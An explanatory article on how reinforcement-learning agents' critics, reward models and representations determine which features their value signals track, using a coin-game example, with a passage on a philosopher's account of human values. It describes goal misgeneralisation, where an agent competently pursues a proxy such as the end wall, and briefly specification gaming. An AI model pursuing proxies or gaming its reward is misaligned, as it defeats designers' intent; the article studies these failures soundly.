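# Which features a trained agent's value signal depends on, and how its representation shapes the proxies it learns

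## What it means for a value signal to track a feature

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most of a numerical reward. The trained agent responds to some properties of its situation and ignores others, and the reward does not always determine which. If two properties always occurred together during training, the agent could have earned the same reward by relying on either. The difference shows only when it later encounters one property without the other.

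In a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past pits and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In almost every training level, the coin is at the far right, beside the end wall. After training, the agent collects the coin nearly every time, but nobody can tell from that record whether it has learned to go to the coin or to the wall. This is a thought experiment, but researchers have trained agents on a real version of the game, called CoinRun.

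### Reward, value and policy

At each step the agent receives an observation of the state $s$ of its environment (here, the picture on the screen), takes an action $a$ (run, jump) and receives a reward $r$. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions or into probabilities of actions; in current systems it is usually a neural network. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of the field, defines the agent's aim as a high return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run $\tau$. In the common discounted form, later rewards count for less:

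$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t,\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a coin worth 10 that lies 100 steps away adds about 3.7 to the return.

A value function is a forecast of that return. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Reward and value differ in the coin game. Touching the wall earns no reward, but states near the wall have a high value in training because the coin is a few steps away. That high value is accurate for the training levels and becomes wrong only when someone moves the coin.

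Many algorithms learn a value function, the critic, to train a separate policy, the actor. The agent plays for a while, and the algorithm then estimates the advantage of each action, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, which is roughly how much better the outcome after that action was than the critic predicted for the state. It adjusts the policy network to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable, and it adjusts the critic's predictions to fit the returns the agent obtained. The agent then plays again with the updated policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, also limits how far each update can move the policy.

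PPO uses its critic only during training. The trained agent picks its actions from the policy alone, so the features the critic responded to affect behaviour only through their influence on the policy during training. Deep Q-networks (DQN) have no separate actor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes them as value-based methods, which learn $Q$ itself. In each state, a DQN agent takes the action with the highest estimate, $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, so any feature that changes which action has the highest estimate changes what the agent does.

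Some training of language models dispenses with the critic altogether. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to the same question, scores each of them and takes the group's own average as the yardstick. In its basic version, with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

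The reasons were practical. A critic for a language model is typically about as large as the model itself, and it has difficulty learning to forecast accurately at every token (word-piece) because the reward usually arrives only at the last one. The company DeepSeek kept the method in its later models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same choice, and according to *OR Else* (2026), the company used it at larger scale to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. This kind of training produces no learned value function to inspect.

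### Four senses of an agent's "values"

The phrase "what an agent values" can therefore mean four different things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The reward that the designers specify is a rule outside the agent. In the coin game, the rule gives the agent 10 for the coin. A programmer can write this rule in one line, and anyone who reads it can see what the reward depends on. Nobody knows how to write such a line for the helpfulness of a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the true reward function is unknown in that setting and that an estimate learned from human feedback is used in its place.

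That estimate is the reward model, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines as a function from a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ to a single number, frozen while the policy trains on its scores. Engineers fit it to pairs of responses of which people preferred one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ as

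$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Anything that the preferred responses tended to have more of, their length for instance, can therefore lower the loss.

Like a reward model, a learned value function is a network that outputs a number. In language-model training it can have the same architecture as some reward models, but it is trained on different targets. A standard reward model scores a finished response, while a value function predicts the remaining reward from an unfinished one. The value function's targets come from the current policy's own attempts, so they shift whenever the policy changes. Two agents with the same reward but different skills therefore have different value functions. For example, the ledge before a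 wide pit has a higher value for an agent that can clear the jump than for one that can't.

Confusing reward with value can make an agent perform badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an imaginary environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0, which it takes a long time to leave. It then passes to an intermediate state with reward −1 per step, and then to a final state with a large reward $M$, before returning to the start. The best policy moves through the intermediate state to the final one despite the negative reward. But if a mistaken reward function assigns $M/20$ to the intermediate state because it leads to the final state, an agent that maximises this function stays in the intermediate state forever, since receiving $M/20$ at every step adds up to more than receiving $M$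 once in a very long while. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Ordinary reward learning can produce this mistake. Suppose a person compares two single steps from the same starting point, one ending in state $s$ and one in state $s'$, and judges them by where they lead. She then picks $s$ with probability $\sigma(V(s)-V(s'))$. The standard method assumes she is comparing rewards, so it fits a function $\hat r$ to make $\sigma(\hat r(s)-\hat r(s'))$ match her choices. With enough comparisons, linking all the states, the best fit is $V$ plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove this and add that with longer stretches of behaviour the method recovers a mixture of reward and value. A reward model for the coin game could therefore learn to reward nearness to the wall because the human judges correctly saw it as progress.

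Lastly, an observer can attribute a goal to a policy from its choices. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the training reward $R$ the intended objective and the reward $R'$ that the agent appears to optimise its behavioural objective. *CoinRun* (2023) defines both for the coin game: $R$ rewards the agent when it first gets the coin, and $R'$ rewards it when it first reaches the right-hand end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. Meeting this criterion does not show what the network contains, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. An actor and its critic can also point to different goals. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, the critic's forecast peaked at a permeable end wall, but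 the agents ran through the wall and kept going.

A "value signal" can be a learned reward model, a learned value function or the preferences that a policy shows in its choices. All three need experiments to decipher, unlike the designers' rule.

### Tracking and its weaker relatives

A feature is a property of a situation that a network may encode, such as an object's colour or its closeness to a wall. A value signal tracks a feature if changing that feature alone changes the signal. To put a number on this, take a signal $g$ and a feature $f$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), make two copies of each situation $s$ that differ in nothing but $f$, and average the difference:

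$$\Delta_f(g)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[g(s_{f=1})-g(s_{f=0})\big]$$

In the coin game, one would paint the coin out of a screenshot, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the critic's output falls. For a policy, $g$ can be the probability of some action or the share of runs that reach the coin. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) applies the same quantity to reward models. Statisticians call it the average treatment effect, $\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))]$, where $X$ is a prompt and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one response with and without some attribute, such as a positive tone.

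The average depends on which situations go into it. Imagine a critic that outputs 10 if either a coin or an end wall is in view, and 0 otherwise. At the end of an ordinary training level, removing the coin changes nothing because the wall is still there. In the middle of a level, removing it drops the output from 10 to 0. We can say whether this critic tracks the coin only after specifying the situations. An average near zero can also hide large effects that cancel. Reber and colleagues therefore separate the effect on responses that originally had the attribute from the effect on responses that lacked it, and report that the two can differ substantially.

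It is hard to change one attribute of a text without changing others. When a language model rewrites a hostile film review as a friendly one, it tends to correct typing errors too, so any change in the reward model's score may be due to the corrections. Reber and colleagues address this by having the friendly version rewritten as a hostile one, then comparing the two rewrites instead of using the original. Both rewrites contain the corrections, so the effects of the corrections cancel. Their proof that this gives an unbiased estimate of the attribute's effect assumes that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction and that they add to the score separately from the attribute.

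People often say that a value signal tracks a feature when they have found something weaker, most commonly a correlation between the two. Suppose that the wall is in view in 98 of every 100 frames that show the coin and in 2 of every 100 that do not, and that a critic outputs 10 whenever the wall is in view and 0 otherwise. The output averages 9.8 with the coin and 0.2 without it, a gap of 9.6, but painting out the coin never changes the output. More data of the same kind would not help, because the gap estimates $\mathbb{E}[g\mid f=1]-\mathbb{E}[g\mid f=0]$, which is a different quantity from $\Delta_f(g)$.

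A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity off a network's activations. It can show that the network encodes the coin's position, but not that the output depends on it. In the usual design of a reward model, the score is a linear function of the last layer, $r=w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the vector of activations. If the network encodes an attribute along a direction orthogonal to $w$, a probe can recover the attribute perfectly even though moving $h$ along that direction doesn't change the score. A network may encode information that its value output doesn't use because an actor and a critic often share most of their layers, and the policy may need that information. A probe trained only on levels where the coin and the wall coincide may also be detecting the wall instead of the coin.

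Attribution maps divide an output among the parts of the input and highlight those that contributed. A common version uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in that pixel. Removing a coin is a much larger change, and the output can respond very differently to it. Maps of this kind highlighted both the coin and the wall for the critic that Langosco and colleagues studied, but the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's output. Researchers still use probes and maps because both can help them choose which edits to make.

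### Proxies and goal misgeneralisation

Suppose a critic's output has the form $aw+bc$, where $w$ and $c$ indicate whether the wall and the coin are present. If the two always appear together, every choice of $a$ and $b$ that adds up to 10 fits the training levels equally well. The critic tracks only the coin if $a=0$, only the wall if $b=0$, and both if $a=b=5$. A few levels with the coin elsewhere can in principle distinguish these critics, but when such levels are rare, a critic that relies on the wall makes few errors.

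If an agent relies on the wall, the wall is a proxy, meaning a feature that occurred together with the intended goal in training and that the agent depends on instead of the goal or alongside it. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent that did well in training competently pursues a goal other than the intended one in new situations. For example, if the coin is placed halfway along the level, an agent that has learned to head for the wall clears every pit, runs past the coin and ends up at the wall.

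This fault differs from specification gaming, in which the reward itself is flawed and the agent scores well by doing something its designers did not want. The coin agent's reward was correct, and the agent scores badly on the changed level. The fault also differs from a loss of capability, which Shah and colleagues illustrate with an agent that got stuck near the top of the map after they flipped its view vertically. They use the term goal misgeneralisation only when the agent could have done the intended task in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues formalise competence by asking whether a mixture of reward-seeking agents explains the agent's path better than a mixture of policies with no aim. They did this calculation in a small gridworld, but it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a more practical check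 by scoring the trained policy with the proxy's own reward on levels where the proxy and the goal call for different behaviour. A low true return with a high proxy return means that the agent has kept its skills but is using them to pursue the proxy.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that goal misgeneralisation requires: training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both. They argue that what happens then depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to settle on one of the many solutions that fit the training data. This leaves three questions about the coin agent, or any system like it: what its value signal can depend on, given what the network represents; which of the features that fit the training data it learns to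 depend on; and how anyone can tell from the finished network alone.

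## How a representation limits what a value function can depend on

A neural network that estimates value works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the observation into a list of $d$ numbers, the representation $\phi(s)$. A last layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$V(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

The value is linear in $\phi$, but $\phi$ can depend on the pixels in complicated ways. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) calls this a two-part approximation. A DQN usually has the same form, with one set of weights for each action, so $Q(s,a)=w_a\cdot\phi(s)$.

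Two situations with the same representation get the same value, whatever the weights are. This would hold for a non-linear last stage too, since any function gives one output for one input. So the coin can influence the critic only if its presence changes $\phi$. Exact ties are rare in networks with continuous activations, but near-ties have almost the same effect, because

$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le\|w\|\,\|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|$$

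A coin that shifts the representation slightly can shift the value a lot only if the weights are large.

### Fitting as projection

Suppose the environment has $n$ states. The true values then form a vector in $n$-dimensional space. The estimates that the representation allows, one for each choice of $w$, form a flat subspace of at most $d$ dimensions. Least-squares fitting picks the point in that subspace nearest to the true values. Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, write this projection as

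$$\hat V=\Phi(\Phi^{\top}D\,\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}D\,V^{\pi}$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the representations of the states and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the frequency with which the agent visits each state. Errors in common states therefore cost more than errors in rare ones. If a group of states shares a representation and has a weight to itself, the projection gives every state in the group the average of their true values, weighted by how often each occurs.

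Many critics never see the true values. They learn by bootstrapping, which means fitting $V(s)$ to the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. This procedure looks for an estimate that stays the same after one round of updating and projecting. The result lies in the same subspace, so states that share a representation still share a value, but it can be a worse fit than the direct projection. For a fixed policy, Mahadevan and Maggioni give the known bound

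$$\|V^{\pi}-\hat V\|\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^{2}}}\,\|V^{\pi}-MV^{\pi}\|$$

where $M$ is the projection and $\kappa<1$ measures how strongly each round shrinks the remaining error. With $\kappa=0.9$, the bootstrapped estimate is at most about 2.3 times as far from the true values as the projection is.

### Missing features and unused features

In this example, the coin game has 100 levels with 20 positions each, and the end wall is in view only at the last position. The coin is at the wall in 95 levels and at one of the 19 open positions in the other five. For simplicity, the coin is worth 1 and the value counts only the next step, so the true value is 1 where there is a coin and 0 elsewhere. The representation consists of a constant and one feature, which is 1 if the wall is in view and 0 if not.

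At the wall, the fit averages 95 ones and five zeros, which gives $V=0.95$. At the open positions, it averages five ones and 1,895 zeros, which gives about 0.003. If the coin is moved to the middle of a level, the value at the bare wall stays at 0.95 and the value at the coin stays at about 0.003. The average effect of the coin, $\Delta_{\text{coin}}(V)$ as defined earlier, is exactly 0 in every situation, while $\Delta_{\text{wall}}(V)$ is about 0.947. Training on a million more levels of the same mix would not change these values, and the mean squared error at the wall would stay at $0.95\times0.05=0.0475$ because no choice of weights can lower it.

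If the representation also includes a feature for the coin, a weight of 1 on the coin and 0 on the wall fits the same 100 levels perfectly. The five unusual levels are enough to determine these weights. If the coin lay at the wall in all 100 levels, a weight of 0 on the coin and 1 on the wall would fit just as well. With those weights, the network would encode the coin but the value function would ignore it. Judged by its outputs, this critic would look the same as one whose representation lacks the coin, since both would give a high value to a wall without a coin and a low value to a coin away from the wall.

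If $\phi$ contains a feature that the value function does not use, an engineer can correct this by collecting levels with the coin elsewhere and refitting only the last layer. If $\phi$ lacks the feature, refitting the last layer will not help, however much of this data is collected, and training has to change the earlier layers. A probe can help tell the two cases apart, because it cannot recover a difference that $\phi$ does not contain. Langosco and colleagues studied a CoinRun critic whose output hardly changed when they removed the coin, which could in principle have been due to either fault.

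A value function can also ignore a feature that its representation encodes and the reward depends on, because the last layer is linear. Suppose a key in a game opens a door only if their colours match. Let $\phi$ contain the key's colour (0 or 1) and the door's colour (0 or 1), with all four combinations equally common. The true value is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit puts a weight of 0 on both colours and outputs 0.5 everywhere. The value function could do better only if the earlier layers computed whether the colours match and supplied the result as a feature.

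These limits apply to any function computed from the representation. An actor with its own network can encode a coin even if the critic's network cannot. When the agent collects the coin, the reward still enters the advantage estimate, so the actor can learn to go to the coin even though the critic cannot use the coin to predict that reward. If the actor and critic share their layers up to $\phi$, neither can depend on information that $\phi$ discards. When $\phi$ encodes several features, the dynamics of gradient training determine which ones get large weights, as the next section discusses.

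### Merging situations without loss

Sharing a representation need not do any harm. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone walking from the bedroom to the kitchen, who has no need to think about where the car is. A state abstraction is a rule that sorts states into groups and has the agent treat each group as one state. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, note that agents which ignore irrelevant information in this way usually find solutions faster. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of an environment: its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.)

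What counts as irrelevant depends on what the agent has to preserve. A strict criterion is bisimulation, which Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, state as follows. Two states $s$ and $t$ may share a group if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

$$r(s,a)=r(t,a)\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr(C\mid s,a)=\Pr(C\mid t,a)$$

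Here $\Pr(C\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to a state in $C$. Each action must earn the same reward in both states and lead to each group with equal probability from either one. Merging such states leaves the value of every action unchanged.

Bisimulation does not capture symmetries that swap actions. In a two-by-two grid with the goal in one corner, the agent reaches the goal from one neighbouring cell by moving up and from the other by moving right. The two cells are not bisimilar because "up" has different results in each. An MDP homomorphism can merge them because it relabels actions as well as states, matching "up" in one cell with "right" in the other. An agent can then solve the smaller problem and translate the solution back to the original grid.

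A much looser criterion merges all states that have the same best action, which preserves the best behaviour but not the values. Because of discounting, a state ten steps from the coin has a higher value than one 100 steps away. If the best action in both is to run right, an agent that merges them cannot represent their difference in value but still plays perfectly. Other criteria fall in between. According to *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024), a 2006 paper by Li and colleagues analysed five conditions for learning an optimal policy.

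Under bisimulation, an agent cannot treat a wall with a coin beside it and a bare wall as the same state, because stepping forward earns a reward only at the wall with the coin. But if every training level has the coin at the wall, the bare wall never occurs, and a representation that records only the wall loses no information about reward on those levels. Whether an abstraction is lossless therefore depends on the reward and the set of situations. Adding a new level can make the same representation lose information about reward, even if the agent hasn't changed.

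Exact criteria for merging situations rarely apply outside small examples. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that such criteria merge nothing in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. They instead study rules that merge sufficiently similar states, such as states whose best achievable values differ by at most a small amount. Such a rule would still separate the bare wall from the wall with a coin, since their values differ by the full worth of the coin. But a least-squares fit weights that difference by how often it occurs, and in the 100 levels above, ignoring it adds only 0.0475 to the squared error at the wall. Ordinary training can therefore lose a rare but important distinction that the approximate rule would preserve.

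### Building a representation from the agent's movements

The criteria for merging refer to rewards or best actions, which an agent does not know at the start. Mahadevan and Maggioni proposed building the representation before any reward comes in. The agent wanders at random and records which states follow which. This gives a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges join successive ones. From the matrix of edge weights $W$ and the diagonal matrix $D_W$ of its row sums, they form the graph Laplacian $L=D_W-W$. For any function $f$ on the states,

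$$f^{\top}Lf=\sum_{u\sim v}W_{uv}\,(f(u)-f(v))^2$$

which is small if $f$ changes little from each state to its neighbours. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the smoothest such functions that are perpendicular to one another. These are the proto-value functions, and a state's representation lists their values at that state.

Smooth functions suit value functions because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. The argument can be made exact when the transition matrix of a policy has perpendicular eigenvectors $\phi_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. If $\alpha_k$ is the component of the reward along $\phi_k$, then

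$$V^{\pi}=\sum_k\frac{1}{1-\gamma\lambda_k}\,\alpha_k\,\phi_k$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a pattern's share of the reward is multiplied by 100 if the pattern never fades as the agent moves ($\lambda=1$), by about 9 if $\lambda=0.9$, and by 1 if it vanishes after a single step ($\lambda=0$). A few slow patterns can therefore capture most of a typical value function.

Mahadevan and Maggioni's main example has two rooms joined by one door, with 57 reachable states and a reward in a far corner of the second room. Two cells on either side of the dividing wall are close in space but many steps apart, and the proto-value functions reflect the distance in steps. One of the first is negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other. About 20 functions per action were enough for nearly optimal behaviour, and using 35 improved it only marginally.

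This representation keeps whatever changes slowly as the agent moves around, regardless of what the reward depends on. Suppose a lamp goes on or off at random at every step and the agent earns a reward only while it is lit. The lamp has an eigenvalue of 0, so a representation made of the 20 slowest patterns omits it and gives lit and unlit states the same value. Mahadevan and Maggioni describe a counterexample of this type, due to Petrik, in which the reward has no component along any of the chosen functions. They consider it somewhat pathological and treat how often it occurs in natural tasks as an empirical question. In *An Analysis of Laplacian Methods for Value Function Approximation in MDPs*, Petrik (2007) works out more precisely when the method performs well and modifies it to obtain a bound on the error.

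The coin would do better than the lamp because its position stays fixed for a whole level, but this assumes that the graph has separate nodes for screens that differ only in the coin. In continuous tasks, Mahadevan and Maggioni join states that are close under a chosen distance measure. If that measure compared raw pixels, two large screens that differed only in a small coin would be near neighbours, and a smooth function would give them nearly the same value.

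### Building a representation from many value functions

Bellemare and colleagues take the reward as given and ask which representation would serve an agent that may have to evaluate any policy. For a single policy the problem has a trivial answer. A representation with the one feature $\phi(s)=V^{\pi}(s)$ and a weight of 1 fits perfectly, but two states with the same value become indistinguishable even if they need opposite actions. They therefore measure a representation by its worst error over all policies,

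$$L(\phi)=\max_{\pi}\ \|\hat V^{\pi}_{\phi}-V^{\pi}\|^2$$

and look for the $\phi$ with a fixed number of features, fewer than the number of states, that makes this error as small as possible.

There are infinitely many policies, but Bellemare and colleagues prove that the worst error always occurs on one of a finite set of value functions, which they call adversarial. Each is the value function of a policy that maximises $\sum_s\delta(s)V^{\pi}(s)$, where $\delta(s)$ is a positive or negative weight assigned to state $s$. If all the weights are positive, this is the ordinary optimal value function. If the signs are mixed, the policy pursues reward in some parts of the environment and avoids it in others. An environment with $n$ states has at most $2^n$ adversarial value functions, which is usually far fewer than the number of deterministic policies.

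Since finding even one of them can be computationally intractable, Bellemare and colleagues replace the worst case with an average over a chosen collection of value functions. The best representation then consists of the collection's principal components, the $d$ directions that account for the largest share of its total squared size. This representation preserves distinctions that make a large difference to the values in the collection and loses those that affect none of them. Proto-value functions are a special case, up to a constant, in which the collection contains the value functions of one random policy under many rewards, each given in only one state.

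*A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* trained networks to predict different sets of value functions in a grid of four connected rooms, and the choice of set affected the features they learned. When a network learned to predict the value function of one policy, its features captured the general distance to the goal "but little else". Predicting the values of policies with a randomly chosen action for each state gave even worse features, because almost all such policies steer the agent away from the goal. Features trained on adversarial value functions picked out rooms, parts of rooms and the paths between distant places. Agents that then learned to reach the goal performed about as well with these features as with proto-value functions. Agents using the single-policy features failed to learn a good policy, even when given more of those features.

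Bellemare and colleagues' criterion gives every state equal weight, so a bare wall counts as much as a wall with a coin, even if bare walls are rare. An ordinary critic's loss depends on one policy's values in the states that policy visits, so rare states count for less. Such a critic may still encode other features, left over from its random initial weights or needed by an actor that shares its layers, but its own loss does not preserve them. The four-room result also suggests caution about single-goal training in general, since the features that were enough to predict one value function were a poor basis for anything else.

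### What DQN and PPO networks keep apart

None of this theory predicts which distinctions a particular network will retain. Halvagal and colleagues studied this in a maze with six left-or-right choices on the way to the goal, modelled on one that neuroscientists built for mice. They trained one network with DQN and one with PPO. Both networks had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and both learned to solve the maze. They then computed the cosine similarity between the representations of every pair of states, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

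In the DQN network, states that are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism had similar representations, while states that merely share a best action were not much more similar than other states. The PPO network showed the reverse pattern, and its critic estimated value less accurately than the DQN did. PPO's actor and critic shared the layers that were studied, and Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the actor's training signal dominated. They also found that only 5% of the pairs of states that share a best action are equivalent under the homomorphism, so equivalence could not explain the PPO result.

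DQN learns from stored past experience and PPO from fresh experience, which might have caused the difference. To test this, Halvagal and colleagues trained a version of SARSA, which learns action values like DQN but from fresh experience like PPO. In a smaller maze, the SARSA network resembled the DQN network, which supports their view that the learning objective is the main cause. Tests on a pole-balancing task and the video game Pong gave weaker evidence for the same view. These tests used mirror images as a substitute for the full set of equivalent states, which was unknown.

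The DQN representation that Halvagal and colleagues describe as invariant to these symmetries can be only partly invariant. By their count, 62% of the equivalent pairs share a best action, so the other 38% require different actions. If the network gave both states of such a pair the same $\phi$, it would estimate the same value for each action in both, and the agent would choose wrongly in one of them. Since the agent solves the maze, its representation must still separate many of these states along some direction. Halvagal and colleagues also acknowledge that states in this maze that are equivalent under the homomorphism have the same value, so the experiment cannot show whether the network has learned the symmetry of the environment or groups states by distance to the goal.

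The PPO result suggests how a critic in the coin game could fail to represent the coin. If running and jumping to the right is the best behaviour in almost every training state, training puts little pressure on layers organised around the best action to encode what lies at the end of the level. This extrapolates from a result in a maze. Direct measurements of critics in games are covered later.

### Whether dividing up possibilities is part of valuing

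The discussion so far has covered only how a representation limits what an agent can value. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz goes further in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, arguing that the way humans divide up possibilities is itself part of what they value. Her example is Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her feelings match her new beliefs. Yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still counts days from sunset. Aronowitz holds that Masha values a secular life and also still values aspects of her old one.

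A state space is the set of coarse options and outcomes over which an agent plans. The agent's situation seldom determines which state space it must use. A person thinking about tomorrow can ask "work or relax?" or "stay home or go out?", and which question she asks can change what she does even if everything else in her mind stays the same.

Aronowitz argues that a state space carries information about values. For example, three robots might work in a hedge maze, where one trims the hedges, one finds the way out and one clears obstacles. The trimming robot's state space has to include the height of the hedges, and the obstacle-clearing robot's has to include the weight of the objects on the path. Someone who saw only the state spaces could make a good guess at which robot had which job.

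In the robots' case, this information merely reflects the reward, because a designer fixes the reward first and then picks the state space that best balances the quality of the plans against the computation it requires. Aronowitz denies that human state spaces arise this way. Her premises are that they contain information about values that nobody could derive from a person's current rewards, and that this extra information has intelligible causes, such as general habits of perception, culture and personal history. As evidence, she cites research on how people divide experience into events. In one study, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction, which fits a difference in how the two languages use motion verbs.

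If both premises hold, reward does not cause the human state space, and other factors predict it better. Aronowitz concludes that the "mere reflection" account fails for humans and that the best explanation is that the state space partly constitutes a person's values. On this view, Masha is ambivalent and could become consistent either by dropping the old question or by caring about the answer again, whereas on the standard view only the question is out of date.

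Some of the premises have better evidence than others. The language study shows that something other than reward shapes how people segment events, but a change of direction in a film clip has no obvious connection with anyone's values. Aronowitz says she knows of no empirical work on the case that matters most for Masha, in which past values survive in a present state space. Her claim that this happens is an inference from findings that people store event boundaries in memory and that memories can be slow to update.

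One can also dispute the step from the premises to the conclusion. A birdwatcher and a pest controller may sort birds into the same species and plan around the same nesting seasons, one to protect the birds and the other to remove them. Their state spaces show that birds matter to both, but not whether either wants the birds there. Similarly, in a linear value function, $\phi$ determines which features can count, and the sign of each weight determines whether a feature counts for or against. One could therefore accept everything Aronowitz reports about state spaces but argue that they reflect only attention, which guides choice without being a form of caring. She replies that attending to someone's interests is part of caring about them, and that her view explains how people can improve their values. In her example, Zaid picks up his brother's habit of planning around birds, which gives him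 a reason to care about them. She says she is unsure whether this verdict is intuitive.

Decision theory supplies a test. In Richard Jeffrey's version, an agent assigns desirabilities to propositions, and the desirability of a broad proposition $A$ is an average over the finer possibilities $A_i$ that make it up:

$$\text{des}(A)=\sum_i P(A_i\mid A)\,\text{des}(A_i)$$

For a Jeffrey agent, the desirability of an act $A$ is the same however one divides $A$ into parts, a property known as partition invariance. The choice of division therefore cannot encode any of the agent's values. Leonard Savage's rival theory lacks this property, so the division can matter even in an ideal theory.

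Partition invariance requires access to the finest distinctions, as the wall example shows. Like the linear critic, a Jeffrey agent that gives the coin a desirability of 1 would rate "being at the wall" at $0.95\times1+0.05\times0=0.95$. But the Jeffrey agent still has the finer desirabilities from which it computed the average, so it switches to 0 when it sees that the coin is gone. The linear critic has only the average. No agent with limited memory and computing time has access to the finest distinctions in an open-ended world. Partition invariance also concerns only the desirability of propositions an agent considers, so it does not guarantee that Masha will ever consider whether she would like something spicy.

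Aronowitz accepts this limit. She says her argument applies to agents with restricted computing resources, not to ideal ones. She also doesn't extend it to every artificial agent, since the mere-reflection account fits the hedge-maze robots well. Whether the argument applies to an agent depends on whether its state space has substantial sources other than the current reward. A network that learns $\phi$ from scratch on a single reward is close to the robots, although its architecture and initial weights also shape $\phi$. A reward model built on a pretrained language model is further from them, because most of its representation formed before anyone collected preference data.

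## Which of several correlated features gradient training favours

Suppose the representation contains features for both the end wall and the coin, and the two always occur together in training. Any division of the value between them then fits the training data equally well. The division that gradient descent reaches depends largely on how strongly the representation encodes each feature.

### Two features that always occur together

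Let $x$ be 1 when the wall and the coin are both in view and 0 when neither is, and let the true value also be $x$. The representation encodes the wall at scale $a$ and the coin at scale $b$, so $\phi=(ax,\,bx)$. If $a=3$ and $b=1$, the wall's activation changes three times as much as the coin's when the two come into view. A wall covers many more pixels than a coin, so a difference of this kind is plausible. The critic's estimate is

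$$V=w_1ax+w_2bx$$

Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the error times the activation that the weight multiplies. When $x=1$ and the error is $e=1-V$, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=a\,e,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=b\,e$$

Both rates contain the same error, so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio $a:b$. They stop changing when $aw_1+bw_2=1$, which gives $w_1=a/(a^2+b^2)$ and $w_2=b/(a^2+b^2)$. The wall's contribution to the value is $aw_1$, or

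$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

The scale of a feature's activation affects its contribution twice, because a larger activation makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that weight. With $a=3$ and $b=1$, the wall contributes 90% of the value and the coin 10%, so painting out the wall would lower the critic's output by 0.9 and painting out the coin by 0.1.

This result assumes that the weights start at zero. Training moves them only along the direction $(a,b)$, so any initial component perpendicular to it remains. Two runs with different random initial weights can therefore divide the value differently between the features while fitting every training level, and further training on the same levels will not bring them closer together.

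### Two features that sometimes disagree

Now let the wall feature $p$ and the coin feature $c$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and let them agree in 95% of cases. Their correlation is $0.95-0.05=0.9$. The reward depends only on the coin, so the true value is $c$. The scales are the same as before, so $\phi=(3p,\,c)$.

Averaged over all cases, gradient descent on half the squared error follows

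$$\frac{dw}{dt}=q-\Sigma w,\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^{\top}]=\begin{pmatrix}9&2.7\\2.7&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad q=\mathbb{E}[\phi\,c]=\begin{pmatrix}2.7\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

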